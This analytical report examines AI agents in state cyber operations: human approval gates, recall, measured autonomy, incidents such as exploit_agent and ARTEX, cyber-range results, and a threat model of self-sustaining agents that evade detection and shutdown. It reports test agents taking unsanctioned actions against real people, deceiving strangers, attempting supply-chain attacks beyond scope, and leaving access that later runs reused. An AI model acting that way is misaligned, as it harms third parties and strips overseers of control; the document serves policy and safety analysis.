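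AISI's own incident is the most useful of these because the institute published how often its agents behaved properly as well as how often they did not. It ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs it found 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3 percent). AISI found no resulting harm. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation also disclosed cases involving the two companies' models on the same day.

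The conditions of AISI's test partly explain the result. The testers deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers, which are filters that block misuse. Some prompts were also misconfigured, so the task appeared impossible within its limits. But AISI notes that agents in some runs went outside the limits even though they had the instructions needed to finish the task properly.

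OpenAI writes that the prompt also did not explain what the agents could use the open internet for, though it named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope. It had not previously been clear to AISI that such instructions were necessary. A human colleague would have known without being told that the assignment did not include deceiving strangers.

AISI then looked for the same behaviour in a simulation, again with the classifiers off. GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out such attacks on simulated internet targets. AISI says the main limitation is that a model may behave differently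 if it detects signs of a simulation.

OpenAI, by contrast, found Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take unauthorised or destructive actions in tests of web browsing and professional computer work. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the software-security company Socket, criticises OpenAI for leaving the independent findings out of its launch announcement, although its longer technical document included them. Both sets of results could be correct. A model may become more careful with office tasks while going further in hacking tasks, and an intelligence service would be using it for hacking.

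AISI's figures come from tests with the classifiers off, and a state's agent might well run without them too. Dotterrer and colleagues argue that military cyber operators will need unrestricted versions of the most advanced models. In that respect, AISI's tests may be closer to state use than to ordinary use. The percentages still don't transfer to state operations, because a state would choose different tasks, write different instructions and perhaps watch the agent more closely.

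### Whether narrower tools and testing would solve this

A government could reply that it would never deploy an agent like AISI's. Its programmers can give the agent fewer tools, restrict it to a list of permitted addresses, and rehearse the operation on a copy of the target's network. AISI similarly concluded that good containment should hold even if a model tests its boundaries, and it is building finer controls on which parts of the internet its own agents can reach.

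This is a strong reply on scope. Limiting the agent to a list of the law firm's network addresses would have blocked all six hospital logins, whatever the agent believed about who owned the systems. The block would also have worked at two in the morning with no human reviewer present.

A list of addresses works only if it is right. If the contractor keeps the law firm's files and the hospital's on one server, its address is both permitted and forbidden, and whoever wrote the list may not have known. The list also limits only where the agent goes, so an agent inside the law firm could still delete the files it was supposed to copy.

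Testing is difficult even for professionals. Besides the faulty prompts in AISI's 122 runs and the open connection in Anthropic's tests, AISI made an error in an exercise that it ran without internet access. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, a misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to a simulated company network than the testers intended. Nothing outside the simulation was at risk. On 1 October 2026, AISI described changes to the security of its tests and acknowledged that work remains.

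Good results in a rehearsal may also not carry over to the real network. Dotterrer and colleagues cite agents that succeeded on imitation networks and then found nothing on a company's live network. They worry that an agent may be less capable than its tests suggest, but it could also be less restrained. A copy of the law firm's network would probably not include a hospital in country D, because A's programmers would have copied only what they knew about.

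A closed list also keeps the attacker from using unexpected routes like the one through the hotel's Wi-Fi company. A cautious service might accept this limit, but one under pressure to get the gas price before Friday might extend the list to "the law firm and its suppliers", which would let the agent back into the contractor's systems and perhaps the hospital's. Published accounts of state campaigns do not show which choice any service has made.

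### Recall

However well A arranges its approvals, some mistakes will get through, and the operator will learn about the hospital only afterwards. Oversight includes what the operator can still do at that point. If the agent has only logged in, stopping it and closing the connections may be enough. If it has copied patients' records, A can delete its copies, but D cannot confirm that it has. If the hospital has noticed an intruder and cancelled the day's surgery, A cannot restore the patients' appointments.

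The unsanctioned actions in AISI's incident took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July. The institute ended every run and isolated the relevant machines within an hour of the alert, but some of the activity had already gone unnoticed for up to three days. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no system designed to watch that test as it ran.

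One agent left accounts and material online that remained after the runs ended, and later agents found and used them. AISI worked with GitHub, the site where this happened, to remove what remained and notify the people affected. Even if its software stopped on command, A's intelligence service would find that kind of help much harder to get, because asking the hospital's contractor to check for leftover access would mean admitting to the break-in.

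### Every action, a few gates, or launch only

A could ask for approval before each action, at a few checkpoints, or once at the start. Each arrangement satisfies some of the conditions but makes others harder to satisfy.

| | Every action | A few gates | Launch only |
|---|---|---|---|
| True account | The operator sees the exact command, but perhaps not whose computer it affects | The operator relies on a summary of hours of work | Officials see the goal and the tool, but not what the agent will find |
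| Time and skill | Seconds for each action | Minutes for each gate | Days or weeks, once |
| Effect of a refusal | Stops one action | Stops a plan or a phase | Stops everything beforehand and nothing afterwards |
| Scope between approvals | Hardly anything happens in between | Depends on limits in the framework | Depends entirely on those limits |
| Recall | One action to undo | Everything since the last gate | Everything since launch, if anyone is watching |

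Having a human approve every action is probably the safest approach for a short, delicate stretch of an operation, but it is impractical over a whole operation. If an agent takes 5,000 actions and each approval takes ten seconds, the operator spends almost 14 hours approving them. Dotterrer and colleagues make the general point that checking every action cancels the benefit of autonomy, but checking too rarely lets errors build up unnoticed.

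The operator would also become less attentive. In the hospital case, the operator gets six chances to notice the mistake, but these may come after 34 logins that look the same. A password and an address mean little without context. The best realistic outcome is that the operator approves the first hospital login, sees patients' names in the result and refuses the other five.

When there are a few gates, the outcome depends on what triggers them. If A puts a gate before each phase, as GTG-1002's operators roughly did, the agent needs approval to use stolen passwords and then not again until it has data to deliver. A could instead require approval whenever the agent reaches a new organisation or country, or is about to make an irreversible change. The operator would then see fewer routine requests and more important ones. Dotterrer and colleagues describe two open problems: where human direction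 is most needed, and how an agent should signal that it needs some. A gate triggered only when the model recognises a hospital depends on the model's judgement, but one triggered by the registered country of an address does not.

Consent at launch can be thorough, because officials have weeks to study the plan, the lawyer can ask for changes, and a refusal stops the operation. For a program like Stuxnet, where an engineer could read the conditions beforehand, this review covers most of what matters. It may be better oversight than five hurried approvals of an agent free to choose its own path. But A's officials could not have known about the contractor's password before launch, because the agent had not found it yet. They could truthfully say later that nobody had approved the hospital. That would not settle whether A was legally responsible, and it would probably not reassure D's government.

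A state could also combine the three, with a closed list at launch, gates for new organisations and countries, and approval of each action near anything fragile. In the hospital case, a rule that held any login to an address in a new country for the operator's approval would alone have stopped the agent before it reached the first of the six systems. The operator would only have had to decide whether to allow that login.

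## How far an operation can run without an operator, and who can stop it

If country A gives its consent only at launch, the agent needs no further approval and no operator has to be present. It is harder to say how much the agent would accomplish alone. The word "autonomous" doesn't help much, because it applies to a program that runs unattended for ten minutes or ten months.

### Duration, stages and difficulty

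An operation is fully autonomous if a person sets the goal and software then makes every decision, from reconnaissance to delivering the results, against a well-defended target and for as long as the job takes. An investigator can measure how long the software goes without a human decision, how many stages it covers in that time, and how hard the target is to enter and stay inside.

A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on the others. A tool that breaks into a neglected web server in an hour has completed a stage or two against an easy target. To get B's gas contract, A's agent would have to enter the ministry's network, find the drafts, copy them out and probably stay there through weeks of talks while administrators watched for intruders. Stuxnet ran for months in a difficult place, but it doesn't count here because it only followed fixed rules.

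### exploit_agent

The best field evidence of an attack without an operator comes from a report that Google published on 16 November 2026. Google's investigators found a publicly accessible staging server, where attackers keep their tools and stolen files. The server held a framework that Google calls exploit_agent, which connected several agents to commercial models and to models on the attackers' own machines.

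When a software company fixes a flaw, the changed code can reveal what was wrong. exploit_agent continuously compared old and new versions of popular web applications to look for such flaws, then drafted attacks and ran them. Help Net Security reports that Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop".

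Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes an attack with no human at any stage of the intrusion, but the evidence doesn't quite support that. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, said in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* that the attackers had automated finding the flaw, writing the exploit code and using it to get in. The server also held scripts for exploring a victim's network and guessing passwords, but a person may have run those.

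The victims were probably easy targets, because the attack could work only on websites that had not installed available patches. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google did not disclose the number of victims or establish that the stolen data on the server came from one of exploit_agent's own attacks. The framework's design would let it run indefinitely, but that is not evidence that it did.

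Google named no group or state. It found comments in Russian, including one with instructions on where to put the access keys for the models, and signs of interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. The server also held a script that deleted other attackers' tools from hacked websites. A Russian intelligence service might well want access to French media, but the script is at least as consistent with criminals competing for the same easily hacked websites.

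### ARTEX and the Swiss attacks

ARTEX covers more stages than exploit_agent and has many more users. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published it in July 2026 as an open-source tool for authorised security testing. A person types a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents turn it into commands. On 13 November, the FBI warned that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August to automate intrusions from reconnaissance to data theft. Some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*.

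The alert gives no total number of victims and does not blame a government. Its best-known figure comes from the compromise of a cloud backup service from the software company ConnectWise. The attackers tried to sign in to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*. The security company Huntress identified at least 162 that they had compromised, or about 7 percent, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. The Vanguard USA instead says the attackers gained access to more than 2,250 systems.

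Some of ARTEX's users probably work for a state. iAfrica reports that Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to Storm-0940, a China-aligned group, and that the security company CrowdStrike found a Chinese espionage group, Vapor Panda, using ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and compromising at least nine. The Vanguard USA, also citing CrowdStrike, reports about 140 breached targets in 11 days. The difference between targeting and breaching may explain some of the gap.

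Even at the faster count, an operator could closely supervise the campaign. That count comes to about 13 targets a day, and an operator who spent ten minutes on each could approve them all in a little over two hours. A fast campaign across many countries can therefore look unattended from outside even if an operator approves every target.

Ordinary criminals have also used ARTEX. South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, in which the gang stole about 8.2 million records. The gang used ARTEX in most of the attacks. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes an earlier criminal case that didn't involve ARTEX, in which one attacker planned, built and ran a mass theft of credentials in less than six hours, using a coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of written instructions for the agents.

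Switzerland's cybersecurity agency confirmed the country's first attacks by AI agents in late November. Its director, Florian Schütz, said four of the five attacks succeeded. Three targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those succeeded without causing major disruption, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Nobody has publicly identified the attackers. The agency mentioned ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI as examples of such tools but did not say the attackers used either.

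The reported success rate of four in five attacks probably overstates how well the agents work. Some of the victims came forward voluntarily, and a company is more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt. The agency's first notice, two days earlier, said the agents got in every time, and the agency didn't explain the change. The figures also don't distinguish a power station's office computers from the equipment that runs the plant, which matters a great deal in judging how difficult the targets were.

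By the measures above, these attacks lasted hours or days and could cover most stages of an intrusion. But the agents mostly succeeded against neglected systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* lists supplier portals, staff apps and old services among the places where ARTEX works particularly well.

### Results on simulated networks

Field reports rarely establish that the software ran without human help, but testers can establish this because they control the experiment. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to take over by itself.

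The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in April 2026, and a newer version did better in May. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on industrial controls.

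AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research networks, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software on each machine that blocks suspicious activity. Unlike the earlier ranges, it contains no route planted by its builders. The model starts without a password and has to gain administrative control of the research network. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Engadget), AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

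| Range | Model | Results published | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | None; 16 of 32 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10; 22 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
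| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11, plus one that an infrastructure fault cut short |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones in an earlier comparison, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. It failed Zero Energy every time, so the new range seems to demand more than The Last Ones did. AISI saw the two Astra models form hypotheses, design experiments and build their own tools, which no model had done on its earlier ranges.

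Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The five hours in Engadget's headline was the fastest run. Twelve successes out of twelve don't prove that the model always succeeds, because one that succeeded only 78 percent of the time would still complete all twelve about one time in twenty.

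### How a range differs from a defended network

When AISI described its ranges in July, they had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alert. An agent could try every way in without hiding its activity, whereas the same behaviour in B's energy ministry might get it removed from the network within an hour. Zero Energy had automated protection but no people or AI responding to alerts. The testers had also turned off one of Windows' security features because it didn't work well in the simulation.

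Zero Energy also tests only part of an operation. The model starts with a connection to the network, and a setup error gave it more access than AISI intended. It finishes when it recovers the administrator's scrambled password. It doesn't have to trick an employee, find a particular document, get data out of the network or stay undetected for a month.

Some differences make the range harder to attack than a real network. Zero Energy has no real users and none of the forgotten old machines found in most companies, and attackers usually exploit both. Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thought it might be better secured than many live networks. But he said the results were no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.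 The test may understate the danger to a neglected company with nobody watching its alerts and overstate the danger to a well-guarded ministry.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation carried out with OpenAI, tested models on real systems rather than in a simulated company. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38 percent), compared with 34 (15 percent) for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous generation.

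### Highly autonomous cyber-capable agents

In 2026, researchers described a more demanding possibility, which they call a highly autonomous cyber-capable agent (HACCA). Such a system could start and sustain a whole operation against a well-defended network for weeks or months without human supervision. At a minimum, it would match ten experienced hackers with several months and up to $1 million to spend, about the level of a major ransomware gang.

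A HACCA would have to not only break into networks but also keep itself running, much as a criminal organisation does. The researchers identify five things it would need to do to keep running, and other cases provide some evidence for most of them.

| A HACCA would need to | Closest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Set up and maintain its own infrastructure | Gemini moved bandcampro's botnet to a new server | He ordered the move and shut down the old server |
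| Coordinate many copies of itself | CyberStrikeAI divided an attack among 44 agents | Coordination for weeks without a person |
| Obtain computing power and money | ARTEX agents hunted for keys to AI services | Proof that the agents' claimed thefts were real |
| Avoid detection and shutdown | Agents in live attacks changed methods when defences responded | A long stay in a well-watched network |
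| Adapt and improve | The Astra models built their own tools on Zero Energy | The same against people who fight back |

Amazon's decoy systems recorded ARTEX agents from early October to early November 2026. In the largest campaign, agents stole keys to commercial AI services and used them to run the models that searched for more keys. Amazon called the operation "self-sustaining", but it couldn't verify the agents' reports of what they had achieved on other people's systems. If those reports were accurate, the campaign could continue without its operators paying for its models.

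The researchers also made a rough forecast from time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. They assumed that a HACCA would have to complete tasks of one working month, or about 192 hours, half the time. At the time, models could complete cyber tasks of about 1 hour 20 minutes, so the horizon had to double roughly seven times. At eight months per doubling, it would reach a month in spring 2030. A similar calculation for software engineering gave late 2028.

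Progress has since been faster than the forecast assumed. By February 2026, AISI had cut its estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks to 4.7 months, and models released later also exceeded that trend. Using 4.7 months in the same calculation moves the date from spring 2030 to about spring 2028. But the 4.7-month figure is for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, so the new date assumes that the 50 percent horizon grows at the same rate.

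Even a month-long horizon might not be enough for espionage. The horizon shrinks sharply when higher reliability is required. GPT-5.2 could complete software tasks of more than six and a half hours 50 percent of the time, but it reached 80 percent only on 55-minute tasks. Reliability matters because an intruder often gets only one chance at a step, since a failed attempt alerts the victim. A HACCA would also be only as good as its weakest essential skill, and these test suites barely measure the ability to stay hidden for months.

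### Why noise costs a spy more than a thief

Google's November report says that current frameworks "trade stealth for velocity". They reach their objectives at machine speed, but the traffic and traces of code they leave make them easier to catch.

A thief can often accept a small risk of detection with each action. If each action an agent takes has a one in a thousand chance of alerting somebody who investigates, a thief who finishes after 100 actions has about a 90 percent chance of getting away unnoticed. A spy whose agent takes 5,000 actions over several months has less than a 1 percent chance. Real alerts aren't independent, and a careful agent would act less often, but a small risk per action still becomes a large one over a long stay.

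Discovery also harms a spy more than a thief. It no longer matters to a thief who has already sold the stolen data, but if B discovers A's agent in the second week of the talks, B can change its lowest price or leave false drafts for A to find. A may also lose a secret flaw that it was using elsewhere, and it faces the diplomatic dispute that its ministers weighed at the start. Discovery does the most harm to pre-positioning, because access that A wants for a future war is worthless once B has removed it.

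Some states will accept the noise anyway. The ConnectWise attackers tried thousands of systems, and a group that wants many victims quickly can tolerate losing most of them. An intelligence service could also have an AI agent break in quickly and then hand the access to patient human operators, as GTG-1002 appears to have done. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that well-resourced states keep an advantage in long, targeted operations. If so, those operations still depend on people, at least for now. Google expects the frameworks to become stealthier and to need fewer people.

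### Who besides the operator can stop an attack

If A's operator has gone home, the company that provides the model may be the next best placed to intervene. It can close the account, which stops any agent that depends on it from making further decisions. Anthropic did this to GTG-1002, but it took well over a week to find and investigate the campaign. A response that slow can still cut short a campaign of several months, but it would come far too late to stop an intrusion that takes three hours.

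Closing an account also leaves in place the implants, the stolen passwords and any accounts the agent created on the victim's network, and a person or another model can use them. ARTEX can connect to Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi, so an operator banned by one provider can try another. The FBI found that attackers mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models, which were capable and cheap and had few visible safeguards.

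Providers may also find it harder to know which users to ban. Anthropic found that the techniques users requested from its model distinguished the most dangerous ones, but it expects that signal to weaken as more attackers use AI for the same techniques.

The companies that host an attacker's software and servers can intervene too. ARTEX's developer removed it from GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and a commercial edition remained, and by early November researchers could see more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels on the open internet. Seizing the attackers' working systems can do more than removing a published tool, which doesn't stop copies that are already running. ExecutiveGov reports that American authorities seized two tools, QScan and QTRouter, from the China-linked group QTFY to cut off attackers who used them. That case did not involve AI, but authorities could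 also seize an AI framework's servers if they could reach them. In ITPro's example, the criminal ran the agents on a company's hacked cloud account, so the host was itself a victim.

B's defenders can stop an operation by disconnecting the machines it uses. This may work better against an agent than it did against Stuxnet, which carried its own instructions. A capable model needs much more computing power than an office computer has, so A's agent would probably run elsewhere and send its decisions over the network. Without a connection, the implant would receive no further instructions. The defenders would still have to notice the operation in time, and the Swiss agency warns that agents switch methods when they meet resistance.

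Finally, A can build limits into the framework, such as a spending cap, an expiry date or a rule that the agent stops unless an operator renews its permission every 12 hours. Ordinary code outside the model's control would have to enforce the renewal rule, because otherwise the agent could extend its own deadline.

### Hosted, stolen and self-run models

The power of these outsiders depends heavily on how A gets its model. If A pays for a hosted model, it can use the strongest ones available to the public, but they come with safeguards. A foreign company can then read the agent's requests, which may reveal what A wants from B, and can end the operation without asking anyone in A. AISI's results with Zero Energy don't apply directly here, because the testers used versions of the models without the public safeguards.

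Stolen access hides A's identity but not the agent's requests. It also means that the customer whose account A is using can end the operation. In some cases handled in 2026 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day, which most customers would notice. One botnet made millions of requests with leaked credentials in about 24 hours before someone revoked the credentials. A day is longer than GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, so a stolen key could keep working throughout a quick intrusion, but it would be unreliable for months of espionage.

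If A runs an open-weight model on its own computers, no provider can refuse a request, keep a record or close an account, but the model is weaker than the best closed ones. The Decoder reports that, in AISI's tests, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were four to five months behind the best closed models on individual cyber tasks and further behind on ranges, which are closer to a real operation. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that AISI thinks open-weight models may match the Astra models' cyber abilities in 2027.

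| | Hosted model | Stolen access | Open-weight model on A's computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the requests | The provider | The provider, and perhaps the customer | Only A |
| Who can cut off the model | The provider | The provider or the customer | Only A |
| Who can cut off the attack | B's defenders and the hosts of A's servers | The same | The same |
| Main cost to A | Exposure and refusals | Sudden loss of access | A weaker model |

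An attacker can also combine these arrangements. exploit_agent used both commercial and local models, so a commercial provider that closed its account might have slowed it without stopping it.

The open-weight model is the most worrying choice for A's lawyer. A provider that notices an agent entering a hospital's network might ban the account for its own reasons, which would limit the damage. If A runs the model on its own computers, nobody outside A could intervene until the hospital or another victim noticed. Until then, A's internal controls would have to catch everything.

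### Which unattended attacks belong to a state

No publicly documented case shows a whole operation that ran without an operator and has been credibly attributed to a state. exploit_agent probably comes closest to running without a person, but Google does not attribute it to any government, and its automation may have ended once it broke in. The attackers in the Swiss case have not been identified. CLOSEDQUORUM is a criminal design that may never have run.

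People were, or may have been, involved in the attributed cases. Vapor Panda and Storm-0940 used a tool that needs little human input, but that doesn't establish how much they gave it. The scheduled jobs of GTG-20006, the Russian group that attacked hotel Wi-Fi companies, are the clearest evidence of unattended work by a group with probable state links. But people had chosen the victims, and a scheduled job may follow fixed rules without any decisions by a model.

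This is weak evidence of restraint. Google learned about exploit_agent from a server that somebody had left open to the internet, and a careful intelligence service would leave much less to find.

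## Whether delegation changes what states can do to each other

An AI agent could greatly change what states can do to each other even if a person always supervises it. If one operator can supervise ten intrusions, a country can spy on ten ministries with the operators it now needs for one, while a person still approves every break-in.

The argument that this would change relations between states has four steps:

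- a shortage of skilled people limits how many cyber operations a state can run
- models can do much of those people's work
- a state with agents can therefore run more operations, for longer, against more targets
- some states will gain more from this than others, so the balance between them shifts

Just Security makes a strong version of this argument. It predicts that one deployment of a highly autonomous agent will do the work of an entire organisation, with many copies attacking a whole sector, such as banks or energy companies, at once. Its main evidence that labour is the constraint comes from Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

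### Why Russia's attacks on Ukraine tailed off

*Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine* (Bateman 2022), a Carnegie Endowment study, covers the first nine months of the war. Russia began with a large wave of attacks that deleted data. An hour before its troops crossed the border, its military intelligence service disrupted the Viasat satellite network, though experts still dispute how much this hurt Ukraine's army. Within several weeks, disruptive attacks "plummeted in number, impact, and novelty", although they stayed well above the prewar level. Bateman concludes that cyber operations can influence a war of this size only at a tempo that Russia could apparently sustain for weeks at most.

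After a successful attack, defenders tend to learn to recognise the malware and close the way in, and the attacker needs skilled people to replace both. Bateman calls this regeneration a key hurdle and suggests that a military might need a standing cyber force many times larger than it needs in peacetime, or might have to attack in short waves and rebuild in between. AI agents that wrote new malware and found new ways in would shorten those pauses.

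But in explaining the decline, Bateman gives similar weight to labour, to weaknesses in Russia's other institutions, and to exceptional defensive work by Ukraine and its partners. Russia also chose to maintain or even increase its operations against other countries, and it made little use of criminals who might have helped. Bateman writes that even if several of these factors had been different, the attacks might not have had much more military value. Missiles and artillery did far more damage to nearly every type of target. With unlimited operators, Russia might therefore have kept up its opening pace without changing the course of the war.

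Two NATO intelligence officials rated Russia's attacks more highly, arguing in April 2022 that cyber operations had been Russia's biggest military success so far. Bateman's evidence also comes partly from the Ukrainian government, which had reason to present an upbeat picture, and from technology companies that wanted credit for the defence.

Labour may matter less in other countries. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, argues that organisation, rather than skill or technology, too often held back US Cyber Command. It says the command was modelled on the NSA's patient intelligence work, and that operations that could help in a crisis within hours take weeks or months there. If so, agents would save Cyber Command little time until it changed who may authorise which operations.

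### How much skilled work models have replaced

Anthropic claims that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. It bases this on cases from 2026 in which a hacktivist, several criminals and a state spy each ran campaigns against many victims. It judges that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. In one criminal case, AI agents did nearly all the work of copying more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports that Google gave a similar warning that month.

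These cases are good evidence that one person can now rob many organisations quickly. They are weaker evidence that an individual can match a state, because an intelligence service can also exploit undisclosed software flaws, use recruited insiders and wait years for results. Anthropic chose the cases, did not compare them with similar attackers who worked without AI, and sells the model whose capabilities it describes.

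In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding up points for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33 percent in the first half of that period to 56 percent in the second.

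The rise does not establish that attackers needed fewer people. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, and they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase. The score does not predict whether an attack would succeed, and the published shares count states and criminals together.

Sixty-nine percent of the users had Claude develop tools, mostly malware, while only 54 accounts (6.5 percent) used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. Models were therefore taking over more of the preparation than of the live work. Preparation still matters, because replacing used-up tools is part of the regeneration problem that Bateman describes. The Russian group that attacked hotel Wi-Fi companies used agents to rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it. Models may also take over more of the live work, since in the second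 half of the year requests to develop tools fell by 12 percent and searches for accounts on victims' networks rose by about 9 percent.

Guru and colleagues also found that a user's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the risk score, with a correlation of 0.28, where 1 is a perfect match. This could mean that models help beginners catch up, or that the best hackers do their most dangerous work elsewhere. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) points out that Anthropic sees only its own models, and that sophisticated attackers may avoid them for that reason. If the most careful states are missing from the data, comparing states with individuals is not very reliable.

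### Flaws and exploits in 2026

If models are replacing rare expertise, attackers should be finding and using more software flaws. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examined this for January 2025 to August 2026. Publicly disclosed flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Attackers exploited only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026, but the number of exploited flaws also rose.

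| | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws, monthly average | 10.5 | 18 |
| Exploited zero-days, monthly average | 8 | 11 |
| Exploited flaws that Google rates high-risk, total | 28 | 75 |

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix is available. Finding one takes some of the scarcest skill in hacking, so if the labour gap had collapsed, the effect ought to be most visible there. The increase in 2026 is modest, and much of it comes from a single month. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 exploited zero-days in 2025, a total within the range of the previous four years and equal to 7.5 a month. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports 22 zero-days in August 2026 alone. Without August, the 2026 average is a little over nine a month.

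Google suggests that most of the growth came from flaws that were already public. Attackers may be using models to work backwards from software fixes, as exploit_agent did. If the totals in the table include the zero-days, public flaws account for 4.5 of the 7.5 additional exploits a month, or 60 percent. Google Threat Intelligence Group described "industrial-scale" use of models by attackers in May. Judging by these figures, any use on that scale has so far mainly involved known flaws.

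ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) quotes Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam, who sees two explanations for the small rise in zero-days. Models may not yet be good enough to find many important ones, or states may be finding them and keeping them secret. He thinks the second is less likely, but it would matter more for the balance between states. Google's data could not rule it out, because a government that found 100 flaws and saved them for a war would add nothing to the count.

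Google also has an interest in the subject, and its *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) presents findings about autonomous attacks together with the company's defensive product. Google's researchers nevertheless warn that exploited flaws are so few that one campaign can noticeably change a month's total.

### Speed, intensity and control

Even if models replace a lot of labour, the additional operations may not achieve much. Maschmeyer argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that cyber operations disappoint because an attacker who gains speed, intensity or control tends to lose some of the other two. Speed is how quickly an operation produces its effect after it starts. Intensity combines how badly the attack affects each target with how many targets it affects. Control is the attacker's hold over the target system and over the results.

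Suppose state A's ministers want state B's capital to lose electricity in the last week of the gas talks. A's operators could probably wipe some office computers at the electricity company by Friday, but that wouldn't cut the power. To cause a blackout, they would have to get from the office network into the control system, learn how this grid switches its substations, and prepare to operate many of them at once. This could take more than a year, and a routine password change might undo months of work. If they hurried, the attack might fail or also cut power to a neighbouring country. The German podcast Percepticon's summary of Maschmeyer's argument also uses power cuts as an example of a severe effect that takes very long to prepare and is vulnerable to countermeasures.

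The trade-off comes from the need for secrecy. An attacker who uses the victim's own systems depends on the victim not noticing. Maschmeyer explains in Lawfare that a victim who notices can revoke passwords, fix the flaws and remove the malware. Operators therefore have to work slowly and avoid changes that someone might see.

A model relaxes the limit on speed more clearly than the other two. It can map the electricity company's network, write code and read manuals far faster than a team of people. But it cannot make an engineer log in sooner, and working quickly does not help if it sets off an alarm.

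AI agents only partly relax the limit on the intensity of cyber operations. They make it easier to attack 50 companies instead of one, but the damage to each depends on what the attacker can reach and understand. The operator's control may even get worse, because 50 simultaneous attacks leave little time to notice an agent going out of scope.

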